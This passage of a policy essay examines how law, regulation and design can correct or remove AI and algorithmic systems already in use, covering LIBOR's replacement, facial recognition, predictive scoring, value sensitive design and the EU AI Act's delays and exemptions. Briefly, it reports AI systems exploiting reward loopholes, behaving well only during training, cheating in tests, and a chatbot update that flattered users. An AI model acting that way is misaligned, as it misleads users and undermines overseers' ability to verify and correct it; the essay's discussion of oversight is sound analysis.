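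The concession matters because the reformers' case depends on institutions that work. The essay announces a new research organisation and describes what it will study, so it offers little evidence that institutions will reform in time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that the US federal government has accumulated so many veto points and procedures that even widely supported measures, such as audits and transparency requirements, had led to no concrete federal action. *The Tragedy of AI Governance* partly blames governments' fear that strict rules will drive innovation abroad. Governments may not use the time that slow adoption gives them.

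### How the law reaches a running system

Legal tools differ in force. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a statute may create a duty but leave the details to later rules, while voluntary guidance may be very detailed but carry no penalty. A statute may also exempt existing systems, as the EU AI Act does for many high-risk systems until someone significantly changes them. Several other legal tools do apply to systems already in use.

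Supervision is continuing inspection by an authority that can demand changes. Large banks, for example, need a supervisor's approval to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. If a model underestimates the losses, the supervisor can make the bank hold more capital until it fixes the model, or withdraw approval so that the bank has to use a standard formula. The bank keeps lending in either case, but benefit agencies and police forces seldom have a substitute so readily available.

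A regulator that issues licences can act faster. In October 2023 a driverless car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Within about three weeks California had suspended Cruise's permits, and within days the company had stopped its driverless operations across the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its permits was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo. But few people relied on Cruise's cars to get to work, and in most places a company doesn't need a licence to sell a model that scores benefit claims.

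Liability makes a harmful system expensive to keep. Renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, whose software scores prospective tenants, arguing that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts had validated the score. The case took more than two years and depended on tenants knowing that a score had counted against them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that liability's main weaknesses include uncertainty about causes and the risk of deterring useful development.

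A public agency can also use its power as a customer. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to protect themselves against dependence on a single AI vendor, for instance by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere. The instruction covers extensions of old contracts as well as new ones, so it can apply to a system already in use when its contract comes up for renewal. An agency in the middle of a ten-year contract has to wait until then or pay for earlier changes.

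Courts usually act on how an institution uses a system. Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model of their pupils' test results, and the vendor kept the formula secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to pursue their claim that they had no fair way to check their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The vendor kept its model, and other districts could keep using it. Courts and governments have also stopped some welfare systems altogether.

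An order to delete a model goes furthest, because it removes what the developer gained by breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, found that the photo-storage company Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. Its 2021 settlement required the company to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, along with the models it had developed with customers' photos. The company said it had already released a newer model trained without customers' photos. Deletion would be far more disruptive if thousands of businesses relied on the model, and a court might hesitate to order it. The remedy also doesn't apply to a model that the developer trained lawfully but that has harmful effects.

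All of these tools need people to operate them. Prabhakar and colleagues say that agencies must employ staff who can monitor a system and decide when to change or retire it. They add that existing policies often don't settle who has authority to monitor an AI agent and intervene while it acts.

### How regulators replaced LIBOR

The replacement of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, shows what law can do when an entire industry depends on something. LIBOR was a set of interest rates calculated by a simple formula, without AI. Each working day, a panel of large banks submitted estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from other banks without collateral. An administrator discarded the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. The administrator eventually published 35 versions, for different currencies and lengths of loan. Lenders around the world wrote contracts that charged,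 for example, LIBOR plus 2%.

Traders at several banks had tried to manipulate the rate, and banks had largely stopped making the kind of loan it was supposed to measure, so many submissions were guesswork. The ARRC (2023), a committee that the Federal Reserve set up to find a replacement, estimated that contracts tied to the dollar version alone were worth some $200 trillion, about ten times America's annual output. The figure counts the face value of derivatives, which is far larger than what the parties stood to gain or lose. Still, a change of one hundredth of a percentage point would have altered gross payments by $20 billion a year.

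Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR. From 2013 they tightened its governance and pressed banks to base their submissions on real transactions, but there were too few transactions, and banks began to leave the panel. The ARRC started work in November 2014, and in June 2017 it recommended SOFR, a rate calculated from a very large market in overnight loans secured by US government debt. Most of the industry regarded this as a precaution. In July 2017, Andrew Bailey, the head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), revealed that the regulator had been working hard to keep banks on the panel. The banks had agreed to stay only until the end of 2021, which gave companies a date to plan for.

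Parties to new contracts could choose another rate. Old contracts were harder to change because many did not say what to do if LIBOR disappeared, and amending a bond might need the consent of every holder. For derivatives, the industry's trade association held five consultations and in October 2020 published a protocol that amended all existing contracts between any two firms that signed it. For other contracts under American law, Congress passed a statute in 2022. Federal rules then supplied SOFR-based rates as the default replacements, according to an article in the National Law Review.

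British law gave the FCA power over LIBOR's administrator. The FCA's *Benchmarks Regulation* page describes how the regulator prohibited most new use of dollar LIBOR and required the administrator to keep publishing some versions by a new method after the banks had stopped submitting rates. This "synthetic" LIBOR gave people more time to deal with old contracts. Its formula added a fixed amount to a forward-looking version of SOFR, according to FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel*.

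The addition was necessary because LIBOR included the risk that a bank might fail to repay, while SOFR includes almost no such risk and is usually lower. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the fixed amount was about 0.26 percentage points, the median gap between the old and new rates over five years. If SOFR stood at 5%, a borrower who owed LIBOR plus 2% would now pay about 7.26%. Without the adjustment, the borrower would have paid the lender roughly $2,600 less a year on a $1 million loan.

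The last panel of banks stopped submitting rates in June 2023, and the administrator published the final synthetic rates on 30 September 2024. According to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024), contracts totalling $400 trillion across all currencies had once used LIBOR. According to the ARRC, the American work alone involved more than 400 organisations in 12 working groups, and the private sector spent billions of dollars and millions of hours on it. The whole process took eleven years, from the first international review to the last published rate.

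Regulators were able to replace LIBOR largely because one company published it and one authority could give that company orders. They also had a better-founded rate ready before they ended LIBOR. The announced end date removed the obstacle in Arthur's model, because no bank would lose business by switching while its rivals waited. Many users were also rich, well advised and afraid of the lawsuits that would follow if LIBOR simply stopped.

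An AI system that scores defendants or benefit claims usually lacks these advantages. Regulators could replace LIBOR with another number and a correction that left both sides of a contract about as well off as before. No formula converts an old fraud score into a new one so that every claimant is treated as before, and the purpose of the change may be to treat some of them differently. Public agencies use thousands of separate systems, with no common publisher. The closest equivalent to LIBOR's administrator would be a company whose general-purpose model many institutions rent, and few regulators could order such a company to keep an old model running while its customers prepared to stop using it. People harmed by a benefit system also have less money and influence than banks, and a remedy that takes eleven years is of little use to them.

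AI is easier to remove than LIBOR in one respect, because a police force or benefit agency can stop using its own software without rewriting millions of contracts between strangers. The LIBOR case is also a warning to anyone who relies on certificates and audits. The administrator had declared that LIBOR met international standards, but the ARRC assessed the underlying market itself and concluded that there was not enough lending to support the rate.

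### The case against facial recognition

Unlike the regulators who ended LIBOR because it no longer worked, law professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosopher Evan Selinger want to end facial recognition even if it works perfectly. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), they argue that it differs from other surveillance in ways that ordinary rules cannot handle.

People cannot easily hide or change their faces, and cameras can capture them from a distance without their knowledge. Governments and companies already hold huge collections of named faces, from driving licences to social media profiles, and the cameras are already in place. An agency that has built a database for identifying suspects after a crime needs only a little more software to scan faces on a street in real time. Hartzog and Selinger conclude that each accepted use makes the next one easier.

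Hartzog and Selinger base their account of the harm on obscurity, the protection people get when information about them is hard to find or piece together. A woman walking into a clinic or a protest has always been visible to passers-by, but few of them could name her, and nobody could easily compile a record of everywhere she went. Facial recognition removes that protection. People who suspect they are being identified will behave more cautiously, even when nobody is watching. Greater accuracy makes this worse, so the argument would still hold if engineers eliminated every false match.

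*The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance* (2019) argues that asking permission does not solve the problem of facial surveillance, because people cannot foresee what others will do with their faceprints, and those who agree help to normalise a practice that reduces everyone else's freedom.

Supporters of regulation reply that a ban gives up benefits, such as finding a missing child or a murder suspect, and that lawmakers could allow those uses under a warrant. Hartzog and Selinger expect such limits to weaken, because companies will lobby for wider use and the public will get used to it. They want a ban before the technology becomes entrenched. They agree with Collingridge's pessimistic readers on timing but are more hopeful about what a legislature can do. Supporters of regulation and supporters of a ban disagree largely about whether limits last in practice. Some American cities have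 chosen a ban and other governments have chosen limits, so their experience can be compared.

### The case against predicting individuals

Kapoor and Narayanan, who count as reformers on AI in general, have also argued that one large family of systems may have no place in public decisions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which they wrote with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas, defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then deciding how to treat that person based on the prediction. Examples include scores for whether a defendant will reoffend or a student will drop out. The definition excludes software that checks what a claimant earned last month, because that is a fact about the past.

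Wang and her co-authors tested eight consequential systems against seven objections. Several of the objections concern the gap between a prediction and a good decision. In a study by Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. This was true because doctors had been giving the patients with asthma intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

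The system may also predict the wrong thing. Allegheny County wants to know whether a child is in danger, but its model was designed to predict whether the authorities would later remove the child from home. Removal depends partly on the authorities' habits, including any prejudice. A model trained on one population at one time may also perform badly on a different population or at a different time.

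Prediction also has limits. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams detailed records on thousands of American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades or a family's eviction. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables. Wang and her co-authors also argue that developers cannot use software to remove differences in accuracy between groups if those differences come from unequal lives and records.

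The last two objections concern the people who are scored. They may change their behaviour to suit the model, for instance by filling an application with favoured keywords, which makes the score less informative. They also need a way to appeal, but a prediction is hard to contest. A claimant can disprove an allegation about last month's wages with a payslip, but nobody can produce evidence that they will not commit a crime next year. If officials examine each appeal properly, they lose much of the saving that justified the software.

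Wang and her co-authors found that the objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily remove them. A developer can choose a better outcome to predict or collect fresher data, but these changes do not make the future more predictable or the prediction easier to contest. The researchers conclude that developers should have to justify deploying such a system, instead of critics having to prove that it does harm. They chose the eight cases for their importance, so the cases do not show how common serious harm is among systems of this kind. Identifying a flaw also does not establish how much damage it does in a particular county or court.

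### The reply that people may decide worse

If an agency removes a predictive system, somebody still has to decide whom to investigate, release or help. Defenders of these systems point out that people also predict badly, and leave fewer records that would reveal their mistakes. William Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' judgements about health and behaviour with predictions made by a formula or similar mechanical method. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly more accurate in only a small minority of the studies.

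*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, examined bail in New York City, where judges were supposed to consider whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model on past cases. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that some judges were much more lenient than others and that cases reached judges more or less at random. They estimated that the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. It could have done this while also reducing racial disparities.

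These results are strong evidence against assuming that removing a system automatically makes decisions fairer. But they come from a simulation in which the court always followed the model, and success was measured by the outcome the model was trained to predict. A commercial product may be much worse than a researcher's model. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, with volunteers recruited online who read a short description of each defendant. The volunteers were about as accurate as COMPAS, and so was a formula that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

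Besides relying on a predictive model or an official's hunch, an agency can help everyone who meets a published condition, take applicants in the order they applied, or hold a lottery among those with equal claims. These methods ignore differences that a good model might detect, but the people affected can understand the rule and show when the agency has broken it. They are better suited to allocating scarce housing than to deciding whether a child is safe tonight, which someone has to judge on the facts of the case. An agency that has relied on a scoring model for many years should compare it with the caseworkers it could hire and train now.

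## The argument for building public values into the systems

Reformers and advocates of removal both rely on people outside a system to notice what it does wrong and act, and by then it may have decided thousands of cases. Supporters of ethical design and value alignment would rather change how the system handles each case. An agency that corrects the rule behind a wrongful debt notice protects every household starting the next day, while a judge who overturns the notice helps one household, perhaps a year later. Design can also be much faster than law. Regulators needed eleven years to replace LIBOR, whereas police chiefs can change the setting on a face-matching system within weeks.

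### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman, a researcher at the University of Washington, began developing the best-known method, value sensitive design, in the 1990s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as something people consider important in life and gives most weight to moral values such as privacy and fairness. The method combines three kinds of investigation.

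In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. The people affected include "indirect stakeholders", who never use the system themselves, such as patients whose records a hospital keeps in it. In an empirical investigation, designers interview, survey or observe the people affected. In a technical investigation, they study how the system's features help or hinder the values, and build alternatives.

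Designers go back and forth between the three. Friedman and others studied how web browsers handled cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a visitor. They first set out five conditions for informed consent, including disclosure and a clear chance to refuse. They then examined browsers from a five-year period and found that in 1999 browsers still accepted every cookie by default. While testing their own redesign, they added a sixth condition, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests agree without reading them.

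Another project put a live view of a public plaza on a screen in an office, as a substitute for a window. The office workers were the users, but the researchers also surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza. More women than men objected to appearing on such screens. A team that consulted only the users would have missed these objections, and a police force that consults only its officers about street cameras could make the same mistake.

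UrbanSim applied the method to public planning. It simulates how a region might grow over twenty years or more if, for example, the government built a railway or a motorway. Its developers committed to fairness, accountability and support for democracy. They let users choose which measures to look at for other values, such as cheap housing or room for business. Some residents wanted neighbourhoods they could walk around, so the developers needed a finer map than modelling car traffic requires. With a coarser map, the simulation would have favoured drivers without anyone deciding that it should.

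The developers also kept UrbanSim's parts separate so that they could add or replace one without rebuilding the rest. Like Collingridge, Friedman and colleagues recommend such flexibility, because conflicts between values often appear only after people start using a system. UrbanSim was an easy case, though, because it advised planners instead of deciding anyone's claim, and its developers welcomed scrutiny. Designers of toolkits for responsible AI have so far made little explicit use of value sensitive design, according to *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (2024).

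### What people can change in a working system

Suppose a benefit agency uses a statistical model to flag claims for fraud investigation, and learns that it wrongly flags too many single parents.

The training data may be the cause. If investigators used to check single parents more often than other claimants, they will have found more fraud among them, and the model will treat single parents as risky. The developer can add claims that investigators picked at random, or delete the field for family status. Deleting it may achieve little if other details, such as the type of housing, reveal family status.

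The developer can also change the objective function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training. Suppose a missed fraud counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful flag as a loss of w. If a claim has a probability p of being fraudulent, the expected loss is p if the agency lets it through and (1 − p)w if the agency flags it. Flagging is better only if p is greater than w/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes count equally and 80% if a wrongful flag is four times as bad. An agency whose model gives reliable probabilities can get the same result by moving the threshold from 50% to 80%, without retraining the model.

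A new threshold does not help if the model predicts the wrong thing. American health systems used a commercial scoring model to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found that the model predicted patients' future medical costs. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and illness, which reduced the disparity by 84% in tests. This is some of the best evidence for the design argument, because the model was already in wide use and the flaw came from a choice its developer could change.

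Constraints are limits that apply whatever the model calculates. The agency's own software could prevent payments from being suspended until an official has phoned the claimant. It could also let an AI agent read a claimant's file but not suspend payments. Developers can also impose constraints during training, such as similar error rates for different groups, although common measures of fairness can conflict with each other.

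An agency can steer a language model with written instructions. If the model drafts decision letters, officials can tell it to name the missing evidence and explain how to appeal, and the next letter will usually do so. However, models do not follow instructions perfectly, and the vendor's training limits what instructions can achieve.

Retraining on feedback changes the language model itself. In the method that Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, people compare pairs of answers to the same request. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. A two-point lead for one answer means an estimated 88% or so chance that a person would prefer it to the other. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. In "constitutional AI", which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the same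 year, an AI model makes many of the comparisons using a list of written principles.

| Change | Who can usually make it | Whether it is possible after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer, often with the agency's records | Yes, by training and installing a new version |
| Objective function | The developer | Yes, by training and installing a new version |
| Constraints | The agency, in software around the model; the developer, in training | At once in the surrounding software; otherwise in a new version |
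| Decision threshold | The agency or police force, unless the contract leaves it to the vendor | At once |
| Written instructions | The agency, within the vendor's limits | At once |
| Human or AI feedback | The vendor, or anyone with the skill and computers if the model is public | Yes, as a new version |

The institution itself usually controls the quickest changes. It can undo them just as quickly.

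### Could AI make government easier to check?

Some legal scholars think AI could help the public and government oversee each other. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a difficulty American government has had since the railways. Complex problems need expert agencies, but judges, legislators and voters cannot follow what the experts do. Courts therefore mainly check whether an agency kept records and gave reasons, and these procedures have grown until they too are hard to follow. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years and required officials to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page explanation.

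Caputo argues that language models could make such decisions easier to understand. They could sort the 700,000 comments by objection, or help a legislator's staff find the assumptions behind a cost estimate. A person refused disability benefits could learn which medical evidence was missing, instead of receiving a form letter. A court order to change a system that handles all the claims would also affect every later case, whereas overturning one biased examiner's decision leaves the other examiners, and perhaps that one too, working as before.

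Caputo also makes a more ambitious claim, that well-aligned systems would need less oversight. Officials have career interests, opinions and a preference for easy work, which their managers can only partly counter with pay and discipline. Training acts more directly on an AI system's objectives. If it could reliably give a system the goals set by the legislature, overseers would need fewer procedures to guard against officials' private aims and could concentrate on whether the system achieved the legislature's goals.

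Caputo calls this possibility speculative and acknowledges that current training methods can fail. A system may exploit loopholes in its reward, learn an unintended goal, or behave well only during training. Somebody has to verify that a system is aligned before anyone relaxes oversight, and the agents that have cheated in tests are a reason to keep verifying. Caputo accepts that the argument works only if checking a system costs less than checking its decisions, and says the proposal fails if audit costs rise as fast as the complexity of the systems.

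A legislature's aims may also conflict. A law that requires an agency to pay people promptly and to prevent fraud rarely specifies how much delay is acceptable to prevent a given amount of fraud, so there may be no single aim for engineers to align the system with. A language model can also give a fluent explanation that is unrelated to why the system refused a claim. A claimant who believed it might appeal on the wrong point and be worse off than with a form letter. Caputo would require explanations to cite evidence in the file and would have agencies test those explanations against similar cases.

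To make this enforceable, Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each important system, covering its purpose, test results, later changes and the officials responsible. Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if independent auditors had verified the system, but claimants could still win by showing a specific flaw. The proposal therefore needs auditors with enough money and skill, and Caputo says existing American bodies would need more of both.

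### One update for everyone

General-purpose models increase both the benefits and the dangers of shared corrections. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Within days the company changed the model's written instructions and then restored the previous version. No regulator could have fixed the problem so fast, but the company had also introduced it to everyone at once, and users had no say in the update or its reversal.

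Suppose an agency uses a vendor's model to recommend decisions on 100,000 claims a year, and an update raises the share of recommended refusals from 20% to 23%. The system would recommend refusing 3,000 more claims a year, although no legislature had changed the rules. If fifty agencies used the same model, the vendor could change policy at all of them without intending to.

Caputo would treat an update with such large effects as a change to the rule itself, so the agency would have to announce it and explain the expected results. The agency could find out what to expect by running a stored set of old claims through both versions before switching, if its contract let it keep the old version until then. Caputo also recommends rights to audit the vendor's system and to change suppliers, and suggests that governments may need to develop their own AI for core functions.

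Public models already exist. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released one, Apertus, in 2025, and anyone may download and modify it. An agency that runs its own copy decides when to change it. But the agency no longer receives a vendor's corrections automatically, and it has to employ people who can correct the model.

### Whose values, and who decides

In the fraud example, w is the number of missed frauds that counts as equal to one wrongful investigation. An engineer can set w to any number. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objects that value sensitive design relies on what stakeholders say they want, and so cannot separate moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims". *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) recounts this criticism and the remedy she and others propose, which is to adopt an explicit ethical theory. Such a theory helps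 designers explain their choices, but people also disagree about ethical theories.

Human rights may be a better starting point, because many countries have already made them law. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) adapts Friedman's three investigations to turn values into specifications, with the affected people taking part. For example, the right to privacy might become a requirement that a street camera's software delete the face of anyone not on the watchlist within a second of capturing it, and an inspector can test whether it does. Human rights rule out some designs, but they don't determine the value of w.

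Caputo thinks elected bodies should settle such trade-offs, and warns of "value laundering", in which officials present a political choice as a technical one. Agencies would have to disclose how they chose the weights and error rates, which would at least let legislators and claimants dispute those choices.

Affected people can also help make the choice. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped build a model of how they would rank the possible recipients, and each model's ranking then counted as a vote on where a donation should go. The researchers found that this improved the distribution of food, made the process fairer and exposed inconsistencies in the charity's earlier decisions. But everyone involved wanted to feed people, and groups such as claimants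 and fraud investigators have less in common.

Something similar is possible for language models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The model Anthropic trained on the results was about as capable as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less bias in a test of social stereotypes. Anthropic later adopted one of the public's principles, on respect for disabled people, for its commercial models. The experiment showed that participation is practical on this scale, but the company still decided how much of the result to use.

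### Designing against an institution's own interest

British police found a way to reduce bias in a face-matching system but later abandoned it. The Police National Database lets officers compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. Unlike live facial recognition, these searches take place after an incident. In September 2024 police chiefs learned from government-commissioned tests that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias.

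The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests put the number of searches at about 25,000 a month, so the higher threshold would cut those with a potential match from about 14,000 to 3,500. These figures do not separate correct matches from false ones, so they cannot show how many real suspects the police would have missed.

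DIGIT reported that the false-positive rates in the tests were 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. At those rates, the system would wrongly suggest somebody in about 550 of every 10,000 searches for Black people who were not in the database, compared with about four of every 10,000 for white people who were not in it. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* linked the differences between groups to a threshold of 0.8. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police forces were using.

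Outside overseers knew less than the police did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, complained that it had only just learned of the bias. Police chiefs had known for about fourteen months.

The Home Office replied that trained staff check every potential match, and that it had bought a new algorithm that can run without significant differences between groups. It planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. That November, police inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), a summary of Guardian coverage.

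This case poses a problem for the design argument because the change was technically trivial. The police already controlled the threshold and had evidence that raising it worked, but they wanted the leads that a lower threshold produced. Friedman and colleagues concede that values may conflict with money and power, but argue that a better design still helps because critics can point to it when an institution claims it has no alternative. Wilding and Boffey could point to the safer setting, but only a year after the police had abandoned it.

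A binding specification, set by law or contract, would do more. It could cap the rate of false matches for any group, require independent tests at the threshold officers actually use, and forbid police forces to lower that threshold without a regulator's consent. The chiefs could still have asked for more leads, but would have had to persuade a regulator who did not benefit from the extra leads.

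The British government plans a law on police use of biometrics. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. To prepare the plan, officials held a public consultation, drew on a survey of 3,920 adults and sought out under-represented groups. If the standards cover match thresholds, forces will need more than their own chiefs' approval to loosen those thresholds. The police could repeat the reversal of 2024 if the standards cover only training and record-keeping.

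## Whether new rules reach systems already in use

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in any large economy. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for systems that make important decisions about people do not yet apply. When they do, many systems already on the market will be exempt. European data protection law and the rules for American federal agencies have no such exemption.

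### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

"High-risk AI system" is a legal category in the Act that covers two kinds of AI, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The first is AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU safety law, as some medical devices do. The second is AI intended for particular uses in eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services.

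The list of high-risk systems, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, covers those that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. It also covers systems that score people's creditworthiness, such as a bank's model for refusing loans, but not those that detect financial fraud, such as a model for spotting stolen cards. The European Commission's guidance page, *Essential Services*, includes checks on whether people are entitled to the benefits they receive, so an AI model that flags suspicious benefit claims is probably high-risk too.

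Algorithmic trading is not on the list. FX Algo News reports that ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, said so explicitly in February 2026. Eurofi's *AI Act key measures and implications for financial services* (2024) points out that trading algorithms already have to follow the EU's rules on financial markets and market abuse.

The Act also leaves out much of the oldest software. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, an AI system must infer from its input how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Some systems that reason from expert knowledge count as AI, but a government could probably repeat Robodebt with a fixed formula and stay outside the high-risk rules.

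*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Providers, the companies or agencies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and make it accurate and robust. They must also design it so that people can oversee it. Before selling it, they must complete a conformity assessment, a formal demonstration that it meets these requirements. Some deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

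A provider can decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, and treat it as outside the category. Authorities can overrule that decision only if they find the system.

### The postponement

The duties for systems in the eight areas were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and moved the start to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

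The legislators postponed the original date mainly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so it does not have to develop and defend its own method. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. Many national governments were also late in setting up supervisory authorities. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than was justified.

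The Commission's guidance was also late. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that on 19 May 2026, less than three months before the duties were due to begin, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* quotes EU officials describing the delay as "about timing, not watering down the law". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, disagreed. They found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). The figures show who had access to officials, but they don't establish whether the meetings changed the dates. Banks, whose credit-scoring models are on the list,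 welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

Others thought the amendments did too little for companies. In the Verfassungsblog article *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo also doubts that the standards will help much even when they are finished, because they must cover fields as different as healthcare and policing, and a standard that works in one may be nearly meaningless in another.

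The missing standards were a problem and may still be one in December 2027. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, and were still developing the rest. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. Companies now know when to be ready, though legislators have already moved the date once and could do so again.

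None of the official reasons for the delay was that banks or agencies could no longer manage without their AI systems, so the delay is weak evidence that those systems are entrenched.

### Which older systems are exempt

Article 111 of the Act contains a legacy exemption for systems already on the market. Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the high-risk rules apply to a system first sold or used before they start only if its design later changes significantly.

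Suppose a company sells a new credit-scoring system to one bank in November 2027, a month before the duties begin. Neither the company nor the bank has to meet them. If the company sells the same version to forty more banks in 2029, those copies are exempt too, because the amending regulation goes by the date the first unit of a "type and model" reached the market. A competitor that launches an equivalent product in January 2028 has to comply in full.

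Other older systems have a final deadline.

| What was already on the market | Cut-off for counting as old | When the new duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the eight areas, for private use | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, for private use | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same two dates | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
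| AI in the EU's large databases for borders, migration and justice | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video, which must mark their output | 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2026 |

An AI system that a welfare office uses to decide claims therefore has to comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes it. The amendment kept this deadline from the original Act but delayed the start of the duties, so public authorities have two years and eight months to bring older systems into line, instead of four years.

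The Act's prohibitions have no exemption for older systems. Since February 2025, for example, the Act has banned anyone in the EU from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile. The same part of the Act restricts how police use live facial recognition. The amending regulation added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which has applied to both old and new systems since 2 December 2026.

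The legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that they spared older high-risk systems to provide legal certainty, give companies time to adapt and avoid disrupting the market, "including by ensuring continuity of the use of AI systems" (quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). This concern for continuity is much closer to entrenchment than the reasons for the postponement are. The legislators expected that applying the rules to systems already in use would interrupt things people relied on, and they decided that for private companies the rules were not worth the interruption.

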